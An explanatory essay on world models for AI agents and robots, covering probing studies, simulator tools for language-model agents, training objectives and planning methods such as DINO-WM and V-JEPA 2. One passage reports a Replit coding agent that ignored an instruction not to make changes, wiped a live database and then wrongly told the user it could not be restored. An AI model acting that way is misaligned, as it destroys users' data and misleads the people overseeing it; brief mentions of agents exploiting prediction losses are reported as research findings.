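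These results seemed to show that the networks had learned recipes instead of a map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since examined the networks' internals and found that this is true of only some of them. One network had trained on random walks, in which the taxi wanders instead of taking an efficient route. Probes trained on its activations identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Probes also predicted which intersection a legal turn would lead to in 89% of cases, when tested on intersections left out of their training.

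They then checked whether the network used this map. With a taxi one turn away from its destination, they edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, from which a different turn would reach the destination. The network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It did so in 8% of cases after an edit towards a random intersection, and never without an edit.

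This network had a good map but still made illegal turns under difficult conditions. Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to the way it stores positions. Thousands of intersections share a small set of dimensions, so their representations overlap. When a ride has already been long and the destination is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens and the signal for another intersection can take over. The network then chooses a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of trips completed under very frequent detours rose from 63% to 72%, which still leaves many of the failures unexplained.

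The networks trained on efficient routes did not have a good map. The next table compares two networks of the same size and training time. The first learned from routes that were close to the shortest, which the researchers varied by changing street lengths. At each move in the detour test, the taxi had a 75% chance of having to take the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

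| Training routes | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Street connections recovered | Trips completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately shortest | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

Both networks learned only to predict the next turn, so the difference between them came from their training data. Efficient routes rarely show what happens after a bad turn, just as recordings of a good driver rarely show the car near the edge of the road. Agents that practise on their own see more mistakes, but they too may concentrate on a few successful routes once they find them.

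Beckmann and colleagues also trained a smaller network with an additional objective, predicting its own next latent representation. Predicting representations, as LeCun recommends, gave the network a better map but hardly improved its navigation. They could recover 95% of street connections from it, compared with 82% from a network of the same size that trained on random walks without this objective. The share of trips completed despite detours rose from 77.5% to 78.5%.

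Larger language models can also learn a representation from their prompt and then sometimes fail to use it when a task requires it, according to a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues that Beckmann and colleagues cite. An agent could therefore read a description of how a tool works and then act as if it hadn't.

### Orbits without Newton's laws

A network can also predict well without learning the rules behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the movements of planets, and it predicted their trajectories accurately. The researchers then tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which the gravitational force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them.

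Their method, the inductive bias probe, tests how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new information. A model that had learned Newton's laws should extrapolate consistently with them, but this one didn't. When the researchers searched for a formula to match its predictions of force, they got a nonsensical law.

This is awkward both for critics who infer a world model from accurate predictions and for LeCun, because the model was trained to predict what would happen next and still learned something closer to a recipe for continuing orbits. Such a recipe may be enough to work out where a planet will be next month, but it is unlikely to predict how a rocket burn would change a spacecraft's path, which a planner needs to know.

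The experiment didn't train the model on the effects of actions, which LeCun wants a world model to learn. A spacecraft that fired its engines in many different ways would provide much better evidence about forces than planets that only follow their orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues also found that models that scored better on their probes did better after retraining for new tasks that depend on the same mechanics. Developers therefore have a practical reason to test what a world model has learned before they let an agent plan with it, even if its predictions on familiar data are excellent.

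## Making language-model agents predict before they act

A developer can give a language-model agent a world model as one more tool, next to its browser and terminal. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026) with nine models that take both text and images. Before each action, the agent could use a simulator to predict the result or act straight away. The table gives success rates without and with the simulator for two of the models, and the share of cases in which each used it at least once.

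| Task | Goal | GPT-5 | Used it | Llama 4 Maverick | Used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Cross a grid without falling | 77% → 89% | 20% | 70% → 66% | 98% |
| Navigation | Reach a place in a 3D scene | 74% → 71% | 34% | 31% → 20% | 99% |
| PrimitiveSkill | Move objects with a robot arm | 19% → 20% | 7% | 40% → 32% | 100% |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets | 6% → 14% | 14% | 0% → 3% | 100% |
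| Four sets of picture questions | Choose the right answer | 68% → 68% | 0% | 60% → 60% | 37% |

In the four interactive tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, yet average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by only one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Llama 4 Maverick's average fell from 35% to 27%, a larger loss than the maximum of 5% given in the abstract. For the picture questions, the simulator was a video generator. Five of the nine models called it in under 1% of cases, and having it available hardly changed the results.

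The simulator was an exact copy, so the problem in the interactive tasks was how the agents used it. According to Qian and colleagues, agents misused about 15% of the simulated results. Some looped or kept replanning without making progress, and others misread what the simulator returned. GPT-4o helped sort the cases, so the breakdown is approximate. When the researchers made the agents simulate before acting, average success dropped on all four interactive tasks.

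The agents also tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess, and the set-up didn't require them to compare several actions as a planner would. The experiment is therefore good evidence that giving an agent a simulator isn't enough, but it doesn't show that planning wouldn't help. The newest models it tested also date from 2025.

### Simulating every option

In WebDreamer, a web agent that Gu and colleagues published in 2025, the harness makes the language model compare possible actions before the agent acts. The language model proposes several actions, such as clicking different links, and predicts in words what the website would show after each one. It then scores the predicted outcomes, and the harness carries out the action with the best score. The language model thus serves as policy, world model and judge. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen,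 2026) reports that WebDreamer raised GPT-4o's success rate on a set of web tasks from 26% to 37%.

It isn't obvious why this works, since a model might learn nothing from reading its own predictions. Chen and Chen examined this in November 2026 using ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household chores. They tested two newer models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and the older Llama-3.1-8B. At each of 1,590 decision points, the model scored four possible actions, and a conventional planning program worked out which was best. The researchers varied only a note beside each action. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which the model chose a best action.

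| Note beside each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| The same predictions, shuffled among the actions | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| The true result | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

True results helped all three models, so these models can use accurate predictions when the harness makes them compare options. Their own predictions didn't help. In one case, Llama was standing at a garbage can that held the CD it needed. It predicted that "going to" this garbage can would reveal the CD, so it scored that move above picking the CD up, although the game's actual response to the move was "Nothing happens."

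Over 134 whole games, however, Qwen completed 81.3% without predictions and 90.3% with its own, about as many as with true results (88.8%). Yet when it predicted that it would find the object it was looking for, it was right only 32% of the time. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each destination, with no prediction, produced 6 of the 9 percentage points of improvement, so most of the benefit seems to have come from reminding the agent what it had already seen. WebDreamer's gain may have a similar source, though Chen and Chen tested only one game environment and looked only one step ahead.

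Llama did improve, by 5 points, when given Qwen's predictions. A world model can evidently help an agent if it contains something the agent lacks, which is a reason to train one separately.

### A separate model of the web

In *Web Agents with World Models*, Hyungjoo Chae and colleagues had a web agent predict the results of possible actions before choosing one. They first found that using a language model not trained to predict these results could make the agent do worse than planning without simulation. They then trained a model on recorded web sessions to describe only what an action would change, since most of a page stays the same after a click. A second network scored each predicted change. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, choosing among GPT-4o's proposed actions this way raised its success rate from 12.8% to 16.6%.

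This is a real improvement, but the agent still failed five out of six tasks, and looking further ahead soon requires a lot of computation. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes shallow lookahead as computationally light but short-sighted, and notes that the number of futures grows exponentially with depth. Before its first click, an agent with four options at every step must make 4 predictions to look one step ahead and 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 to look three steps ahead.

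Developers can avoid this overhead by using the world model only in training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and Android phones. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train agents in about 4,000 simulated environments and report that the agents improved on two benchmarks. An agent trained this way can act without running the simulator, as Dreamer 4 did in Minecraft.

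### Training the policy to predict

Another option is to train the policy itself to predict. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, took terminal output, which agent training usually masks, and put it back into the loss during reinforcement learning:

L = L_RL + λ · L_env

L_RL is the usual loss on the agent's actions, and L_env is large when the agent gave a low probability to the output that followed its commands. L_env should help most on hard tasks, where every attempt may fail but the error messages still show what each command did.

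Adding L_env to the training raised the success rate on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench-2.0 from 2.7% to 5.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 5.2% to 10.8% for Qwen3-14B. A version of Qwen3-8B that had already been trained to imitate about 15,000 expert demonstrations improved only from 7.6% to 7.9%. L_env also made the models much better at predicting what followed another model's commands, an ability that ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed.

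These results seem to conflict with the Nvidia experiment, in which unmasking tool results during midtraining made an agent worse. The methods differ in at least two ways that could matter. ECHO uses the results of the agent's own current actions, and it gives them a small weight, λ = 0.05. At λ = 0.2, some runs collapsed into useless commands with easily predictable output. An agent can reduce its prediction errors this way without learning more about its surroundings.

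ECHO agents don't have to state a prediction before they act, so any gain in foresight stays implicit. The same is true of Early Experience, a 2025 method in which an agent tries alternatives to the demonstrated actions and trains on predicting what they lead to. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared an adaptation of this method with their own, which does make the agent write a forecast first. Their training has three stages:

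1. In midtraining, they insert forecasts into recorded attempts. Another language model writes these after seeing how the attempt continued, and adds an estimated probability of success.
2. A shorter imitation stage teaches the agent to write forecasts in a fixed format.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and also good forecasts. A forecast earns reward if its keywords turn up later in the attempt and if its stated confidence is realistic.

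The reward for confidence is I − (q − I)², where q is the stated probability of success and I is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that states 80% gets 0.96 for a right answer and −0.64 for a wrong one. If it states 50%, it gets 0.75 or −0.25. For a given success rate, the average reward is highest when q equals that rate, so overstating confidence lowers the average reward.

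On seven sets of questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia, an agent trained with ordinary imitation and reinforcement learning averaged 46.1. The Early Experience method averaged 48.4 and the three-stage method 50.6. A model that went through the new midtraining but then learned to act without writing forecasts scored 45.2, which suggests that writing them out mattered. In mathematics, the gain over ordinary training was smaller, from 28.0 to 29.5. All these results come from one model with 2 billion parameters. The agent forecasts the results of only the plan it intends to follow, so it still doesn't compare alternatives.

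*WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on a problem where checking is expensive. Its agent designs molecules, and must predict five properties and an overall score for each molecule before submitting it for evaluation. Every method could evaluate 3,000 molecules. An agent built on Qwen3-8B that refined its designs over several rounds reached a best score of 4.07 without predictions and 4.33 with them, before any extra training. Scores varied by about 0.1 between runs, so the difference is probably real. For models that proposed molecules in a single round, the effect was no larger than the variation between runs, and with Qwen2.5-7B the score fell slightly. Prediction seems to have helped most when the agent could compare its predictions with the result and try again.

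### World models written as programs

Language models are good at writing code, so an agent can also write its world model as a program. WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis presented in 2024, writes Python code that predicts the result of each action, and revises the code when an observation contradicts it. People can read and correct such a model, and the computer runs it exactly as written.

*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to four Atari games. A language model wrote a small simulator from selected moments of recorded play and a file describing the game's objects, actions and layout. A second language model then played the real game, and before each decision it received the simulator's prediction for every available action. A prediction counted as correct only if it put the player on exactly the right pixel several frames later.

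In Assault, a shooting game, the program predicted positions correctly for 95% of the actions that the model Qwen3-Coder chose. When Qwen3-Coder predicted the positions itself, it was correct for 3%. Language models can apparently write rules of motion that they can't apply reliably in text. The program relied on human help, though. In Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game, accuracy on unseen single steps fell from 46% to 24% when the researchers left out the description of the game.

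More accurate predictions didn't reliably lead to better play. Qwen3-Coder reached five of eight subgoals in Montezuma's Revenge whether it used the program, its own predictions or an older method, although the program was far more accurate for the actions the model chose. Dong and colleagues compared pairs of prediction sources across games and players. In the 56 pairs that differed in accuracy, the more accurate source led to better results in 16, equal results in 28 and worse results in 12. Each result comes from a single run, so chance explains some of this. Another reason is that the programs are deterministic, while enemies in these games appear and move partly at random.

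### What the agent doesn't know

All these methods predict what an action will do. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, argue that an agent also needs to know how uncertain it is about the present. Their example is a driver who wants to change lanes and can't see the blind spot. If there is a 5% chance that the blind spot hides a car, a simulator that samples ten possible futures will show ten safe lane changes about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Even if one of the ten shows a crash, the driver can't tell whether the danger comes from a car that is already there, which a glance over the shoulder would reveal, or from something unpredictable that might happen later.

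Kumar and colleagues therefore add a belief, a probability for each possible current state given everything observed so far. In ALFWorld, the belief covers where objects might be. If an egg is equally likely to be in any of five places, including the fridge, each gets 20%. When the agent opens the fridge and finds no egg, the fridge's probability drops to zero and the other four rise to 25% each. The agent can ask "where is the egg?" and get these probabilities, and it can separately check whether an action is possible.

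The researchers tested three language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three text games. Every agent did better with both beliefs and action checks. Sonnet gained little in the two games it already played almost perfectly, but a good deal in BabyAI, where the agent sees only part of a grid. Beliefs helped more than a plain record of what the agent had seen. This fits Chen and Chen's finding that reminders of past observations produced most of the gain from simulation. Both experiments suggest that agents lose track of the present state, a problem that better predictions of the future wouldn't solve.

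However, the researchers wrote the beliefs by hand and included facts about how the games work. In one game, Sonnet failed to find an egg because it kept searching places where the game never puts eggs. The belief list left those places out, so the agent using it soon reached the garbage can where the egg was. A learned world model would have to discover such facts, and its beliefs could be wrong.

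### When trying is cheaper than predicting

Many software actions don't need a prediction, because the agent can try them and see what happens. A coding agent renaming a function can make the change in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, then run the tests and read the errors, instead of predicting which parts of a large program will break. If the change was a mistake, the agent can quickly restore the old code from version control, which stores earlier versions of every file. The agent learns the consequences by running the real program, so nobody has to train a world model to predict them.

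Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, make a related case against predicting tool results. Search results are hard to predict because web pages keep changing, and test results are hard to predict because they depend on the exact state of the computer. An agent can easily get both by running the search or the test. They argue that agents more often go wrong by misjudging what they have already observed. For example, an agent may stick to a plan that the evidence has contradicted, or treat partial progress as success.

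A different kind of prediction uses a model trained to judge whether each proposed action will advance the task, provide useful information or waste effort. The judge replaces wasteful actions before the agent carries them out. Across six benchmarks in search, terminal work and software, this raised the average score of an agent built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 42.2 to 48.8. Having another model pick the best of three complete attempts gave 45.6. On terminal tasks, the trained judge raised the agent's score from 37.1 to 48.3, but using the agent's own untrained model as the judge lowered it to 30.7. With a stronger agent, the gains on terminal and software tasks were limited, perhaps because the judge was then weaker than the agent it was correcting.

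Whether prediction pays depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose one command in 1,000 does damage. If undoing the damage takes a minute, the average cost is 0.06 seconds per command, and almost any prediction would take longer than that. If the damage destroys 500 hours of work, the average cost is 30 minutes per command. A predictor that caught only half of the harmful commands would then save 15 minutes each time, minus the time lost to false alarms. (The figures are invented, but the gap between the two cases is realistic.)

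An action can also be too expensive to try, even if it is harmless. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose better ways of training other language models. Testing one proposal on a model with 486 million parameters takes about 45 hours on a top-end graphics processor. Reinforcement learning would need 25,600 such tests, which would cost more than $16 million. The researchers instead had a frozen language model predict each proposal's benefit from records of real experiments, and they periodically tested some of the highest-rated proposals to correct its predictions. Without these corrections, the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random, an example of model exploitation. The model trained with the corrected predictor made proposals for one class of language models that produced, on average, more than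 twice the improvement of those from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol.

### A deleted database

Trying first fails when the agent wrongly assumes it is working somewhere safe. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent observed the result only after the data were gone.

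The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. He tried anyway, and it worked. An agent that relies on undoing its mistakes still has to predict whether it can undo them.

LeCun's supporters can fairly cite the case, since an agent that had predicted that its command would erase customer records, and rated that outcome as very bad, would have chosen something else. But the agent also broke a direct instruction, which it could have followed without a world model. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one and add a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing code. Separating the databases makes mistakes easier to undo without requiring the agent to predict better.

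That works for data a company can copy, but nobody can take back a payment that a stranger has withdrawn or a password that an agent has published. The agent has to predict the results of such actions, or ask a person, before it acts. These actions are also hard to learn about from experience, because harmful results are rare in training data, developers can't let an agent practise the actions freely, and Richens and colleagues' theorem guarantees little about rare results.

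## How planning with a learned world model works

Predicting what an action will do before trying it matters more for a robot than for a coding agent, because a robot can't undo a mistake like dropping a cup by restoring an earlier version. Researchers have built robots that plan in LeCun's sense, by using a learned world model to compare many possible movements. Most of these robots use model-predictive control, which means they replan after each short movement.

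### The planning loop

Suppose a robot arm must put a cup on a plate, and its user gives it the goal as a photograph of the cup on the plate. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, set out a procedure that would handle the task as follows:

1. An encoder network turns the current camera image into a latent representation z[0], and the goal photograph into z[g].
2. The planner draws a set of candidate action sequences a[0], …, a[T−1], at first more or less at random.
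3. For each candidate, the world model P predicts one latent representation after another, up to ẑ[T].
4. The planner computes each candidate's cost, which is the distance between ẑ[T] and z[g].
5. It uses the costs to draw better candidates, and repeats steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.
6. The robot carries out the first few actions of the best sequence.
7. The camera takes a new image, and the loop returns to step 1.

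In mathematical terms, the planner is looking for

a*[0], …, a*[T−1] = argmin ‖ẑ[T] − z[g]‖², where ẑ[0] = z[0] and ẑ[t+1] = P(ẑ[t], a[t])

The hat on ẑ marks a prediction, T is the horizon, and argmin means the action sequence that makes the expression after it as small as possible. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. Papers that use rewards instead of costs maximise rather than minimise. In *World-Value-Action Model* (2026), for example, the planner maximises the expected value of Σ γ^i R(s[t+i], a[t+i]), where R is the reward for taking an action in a state and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

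If the user wants the cup in the sink instead, they only need to supply a different photograph. But this formula scores only the last predicted state, so a path that takes the arm within a centimetre of someone's face gets the same score as a safe one if both end in the same place.

### Three ways to search

A robot arm's action is typically a list of continuous numbers, such as how far to move the gripper in each direction, so the planner can't try every possibility. Zhou and colleagues instead use the cross-entropy method. The planner starts with a bell curve for each number in the action sequence and draws, say, 100 sequences from these curves. It scores each one and keeps the best 10. Then it refits the curves to those 10 and draws another 100. After several rounds the curves are narrow, and the planner can use their centres as its plan.

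This method needs only predictions from the world model, so it works with almost any model, and a graphics processor can evaluate many candidates at once. The search gets harder as the plan includes more numbers to choose. If each action of a robot arm is described by 7 numbers, a one-step plan has 7 to choose and a ten-step plan has 70. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) analyses a search that spreads its candidates over a region and picks the best. Halving the spacing between candidates takes 4 times as many candidates in two dimensions and 128 times as many in seven. The paper's planner therefore searches only over the gripper's target position and sometimes its angle, and leaves the detailed movements to a separate controller.

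Gradient descent needs far fewer candidates. If the world model is a neural network, the planner can calculate how a small change in each action would change the cost, and adjust all the actions at once:

a[t] ← a[t] − η · ∂C/∂a[t]

Here C is the cost, ∂C/∂a[t] is its slope with respect to the action at step t, and η is a small step size. Developers train neural networks the same way, except that here the weights stay fixed and the actions change. Differentiable world models make this calculation possible, and LeCun recommends them on his slides.

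Gradient descent has often worked badly in practice. Zhou and colleagues compared it with the cross-entropy method by having an agent plan a whole sequence of actions with each and carry it out without replanning. In a simulated maze, the agent reached 22% of the goals with gradient descent and 80% with the cross-entropy method. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position, the figures were 28% and 86%. A likely reason is that the slope only describes the effect of tiny changes. When the gripper is still 10 centimetres from a cup, moving it a millimetre doesn't affect the cup, so the slope doesn't show that grasping the cup would help. Gradient descent fits problems where the cost changes smoothly, such as moving an empty gripper to a point in space. Zhou and colleagues suspect that changing how the world model is trained could make gradient descent work on more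 problems.

Tree search suits board games because each position has a limited number of possible moves. The planner starts from the current position, adds a branch for a possible move, then adds branches for the replies, and mostly explores the branches that look best so far. DeepMind's AlphaZero played chess and Go this way, using the rules of the game as its world model. Its successor MuZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns its model instead. It turns the board or the screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and predicts how this state changes with each move. From each hidden state it also predicts which moves are promising, how the game is likely to end and what reward comes next. The search uses the promising moves to choose where to branch, and the estimate of the final result means it doesn't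 have to play every line to the end. MuZero reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on Atari games.

Unlike the world model LeCun wants, MuZero's learns only to predict good moves, results and rewards, so its hidden state need not describe the board. This makes the search efficient but ties the model to one objective. If someone asked MuZero to lose at chess as quickly as possible, its estimates of good moves and likely results would be wrong for that goal, even though the rules would be the same.

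### Replanning with a wrong model

No learned world model is exactly right, but replanning can make up for some errors. Suppose a cart stands 2 units from its goal. Its world model predicts x′ = x + a, where x is the cart's position, a is the commanded movement and x′ is the next position. But the wheels slip, so the actual next position is x′ = x + 0.8a. The planner looks two steps ahead and splits the remaining distance into two equal steps. The cart takes only the first step, then the planner measures its position and plans again.

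| Gap before the step | Commanded movement | Actual movement | Gap after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.288 | 0.43 |

At each step, the planner commands a move of half the remaining gap, and the cart covers 80% of that distance, so 60% of the gap is left. After ten steps, the cart is about 0.01 units from the goal. If it had carried out the original two-step plan without replanning, it would have moved 1.6 units and stopped 0.4 units short.

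Replanning is slower at first. The cart that replans doesn't get closer than 0.4 until its fourth step. The model's error is only a small part of the reason, since even with a perfect model the gap would only halve with each step, from 2 to 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. The planner spreads the remaining distance over two steps, but the cart takes only the first before the planner makes a new two-step plan. The cart would close the gap faster if the planner's objective also counted the distance left after the first step.

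The cart gets there because the model is right about the direction of movement, and because each plan starts from the measured position instead of the predicted one, so errors don't accumulate. If the cart moves k times as far as commanded, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − k/2. The gap shrinks for any k between 0 and 4, so the model can be very wrong about how far the cart moves.

Other errors defeat it:

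- If someone has wired the motor backwards, so that k = −0.8, the gap grows from 2 to 2.8 and then 3.92.
- If k = 5, the cart overshoots by more each time. It ends up 3 units beyond the goal, then 4.5 units short of it.
- If the cart is on a slope and rolls back 0.3 units at every step, it gets stuck 0.75 units from the goal. There the planner commands 0.375, the cart gains 0.3, and the slope takes it back.
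- If k = 2.5, the first step takes the cart half a unit past the goal. It would return on the next step, but if the table ends 0.3 units past the goal, the cart has already fallen off.

Replanning does not correct the model in any of these cases. The planner has the information it needs after one step, when a commanded movement of 1 produces a movement of −0.8, but it must use that information to update the model as well as the position.

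In DINO-WM's simulations, the errors were mostly harmless. When Zhou and colleagues let the planner replan instead of carrying out its whole first plan, its success rate rose from 80% to 98% in the maze, from 74% to 96% in a task with two rooms and a door, and from 86% to 90% in Push-T.

### Practising in imagination

A developer can also use a world model to train a policy and then let the policy act alone, as with Dreamer 4 in Minecraft. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes using simulated experience to improve a policy from planning at the time of acting. The two are easy to confuse because both involve imagined rollouts.

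*TransDreamer* (2022) describes how the Dreamer agents learn. Training starts from a state in the agent's stored experience. The current policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next state, the policy chooses again, and so on for H steps. The world model also predicts the reward at each step, and a separate value network v estimates the reward still to come after the last one. Together these give an estimate of how good the starting state is under the current policy:

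V(s[t]) = r[t] + γ·r[t+1] + … + γ^(H−1)·r[t+H−1] + γ^H·v(s[t+H])

The update then changes the policy's weights to raise such estimates. It can use the policy-gradient method or calculate gradients through the world model, as in planning by gradient descent. Dreamer uses those gradients to improve a policy that will act in every later situation, whereas a planner uses them to improve a plan for one situation and then discards it.

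*Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) says the value network also makes the agent less short-sighted than a planner with a fixed horizon, because its estimates include rewards beyond the end of the imagined rollout. Planners can also add a value estimate to the end of each rollout, as MuZero does and as LeCun's critic is meant to do.

Dreamer does its heavy computation during training, so its trained policy can act quickly. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports that the third version learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. But Dreamer has to train again on imagined experience for a new goal, while a planner needs only a new goal image.

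*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, compares Dreamer 4's training with that of LLMs. Both learn from a huge and varied set of recordings, then go through reinforcement learning on sequences they generate themselves. The overview also says that in an LLM the policy and the world model are the same network. That is a fair description of a model working through a mathematics problem, where the model writes everything after the question. It fits a coding agent less well, because the agent's tool results come from a real computer.

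### DINO-WM in simulation

DINO-WM showed that a planner could reach goals it had never trained for by using a world model learned from recorded images and actions. It uses Meta's pretrained image network, DINOv2, as a fixed encoder and trains only a fairly small network to predict how the encoding changes with each action. The training data contained no rewards or task descriptions. It consisted of 2,000 recordings of random movement for the maze, and 18,500 recordings for Push-T that replayed expert demonstrations with varying amounts of noise.

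On 50 pairs of starting points and goals per task, the planner succeeded in 98% of cases in the maze, 96% in the two-room task, 92% when moving a two-jointed arm to a given pose and 90% in Push-T. Zhou and colleagues also trained DreamerV3's world model on the same data, without rewards, and used it for planning. It succeeded in every case in the maze and the two-room task but reached only 64% of the arm poses and 30% of the Push-T goals. The quality of the world model therefore mattered more as the physics became more complicated.

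These tasks were short. The Push-T goals lay within 25 steps, and each prediction covered five steps, so the planner had to look only about five predictions ahead. The Push-T success rate fell to 8% with 200 recordings instead of 18,500. With block shapes that were missing from the training data, it was 34%, which is better than the other world models managed but still poor for an agent that is supposed to handle new situations.

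All the alternatives in these comparisons were also world models, so the experiments don't show whether planning beats a policy. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) later made that comparison on Push-T with the same dataset. For goals 25 steps away, DINO-WM's planner succeeded in 84% of cases, compared with 55% for the best of three policies trained by reinforcement learning. The planner lost this advantage for goals 75 steps away, succeeding in 17% of cases compared with 20% for the best policy.

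### V-JEPA 2 on real robot arms

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of planning to real robots. The researchers first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public dataset of people steering a Franka arm, a common research robot, through tabletop tasks. The recordings included failures, and the researchers used no labels for task or success. Each action was a list of 7 numbers for the changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening.

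They tested the planner on Franka arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, with 10 trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model that accepts goal images. Octo's developers had trained it on over a million robot recordings, and Assran and colleagues trained it further on all of Droid. The table gives average success rates across both laboratories.

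| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 planner |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

This is a strong result for a planner with only 62 hours of robot data and no training in either laboratory. But some of its advantage may come from better visual perception rather than planning, because it also had an encoder trained on a million hours of video, which Octo lacked.

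The planner also looked only one action ahead. It considered movements of up to about 13 centimetres and picked the one whose predicted result looked most like the goal image. Assran and colleagues compare the reaching task to visual servoing, an older technique in which a robot continually corrects its movement using camera images.

For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers did the longer-range planning themselves by giving the robot three goal images: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The robot spent 4 steps working towards the first image, 10 towards the second and 4 towards the third. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, and the robot's base was often out of view.

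### Planners and policies on the same tasks

In 2026 researchers compared planners with stronger policies on real robots, and also tested planners without anyone supplying intermediate images. The policies were π0.5, the model that tidied unfamiliar homes, and its predecessor π0. In the table, a "direct planner" aims directly for an image of the finished task, and an "assisted planner" also gets intermediate goals or suggested actions from another source.

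| Study | Task | Policy alone | Direct planner | Assisted planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | Pick up a cup and place it | 68% (π0.5) | 0% | 70% |
| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | Pick up a box and place it | 36% (π0.5) | 0% | 60% |
| *PILOT* | Four pick-and-place tasks | 14% (π0) | 0% | 69% |
| *World Action Planner* | Put a can in a basket | 0% (π0.5) | not tested | 65% |

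*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* used V-JEPA 2's own planner as its direct planner. That planner had placed 80% of cups when people gave it the intermediate images, but it placed none when given only the final image. To pick up a cup, the arm must first move away from where it should end up. A planner that looks only one or two steps ahead rates that move poorly because it makes the image less like the goal.

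The assisted planner in that study had a second world model that predicts over longer time steps and generates the intermediate goals. With the cup, it beat π0.5 by only one success in 50 trials. Its lead with the box, 30 successes to 18, is more convincing. The comparison may favour the planners because they received an image showing exactly where the object should go, while the policies received their goals in words. However, the planner's world models had trained on about 130 hours of robot recordings, roughly 1/77 of the data used to train the policies.

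In *PILOT*, Liu, Cui and Desingh (2026) combined a planner with a policy, π0. They fine-tuned π0 and a video generator on the same 40 demonstrations, 10 for each task. The generator produces a short video of the task going well, and the planner uses six of its frames as intermediate goals. The cross-entropy method starts its search around the movement π0 outputs, and the planner uses the world model's predictions to choose between the alternatives.

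In 80 trials on a real arm, π0 alone succeeded 11 times. The planner succeeded 44 times with the generated goals and 55 times when it also had π0's suggestions, though most of the improvement from 44 to 55 came from one of the four tasks, moving a pencil case into a box. π0 was at some disadvantage because the world model had trained on five hours of unstructured play with the robot that π0 hadn't trained on. In a simulated set of ten two-stage tasks, the planner with generated goals succeeded 22% of the time, which was worse than π0's 38%, but combining the two raised the success rate to 60%.

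Zhang, Huang and Du ran the cleanest test of prediction. In their system, a general vision-language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, proposes where the gripper should go. A world model then generates a video of the proposed movement, and Gemini checks it for problems. In one case the video showed a can about to hit the rim of a basket, so the system raised the gripper. Gemini then compares videos of a few neighbouring positions and picks the best. Nobody had demonstrated the task, so the researchers adapted the world model using the only recordings of it, which were 10 failed attempts.

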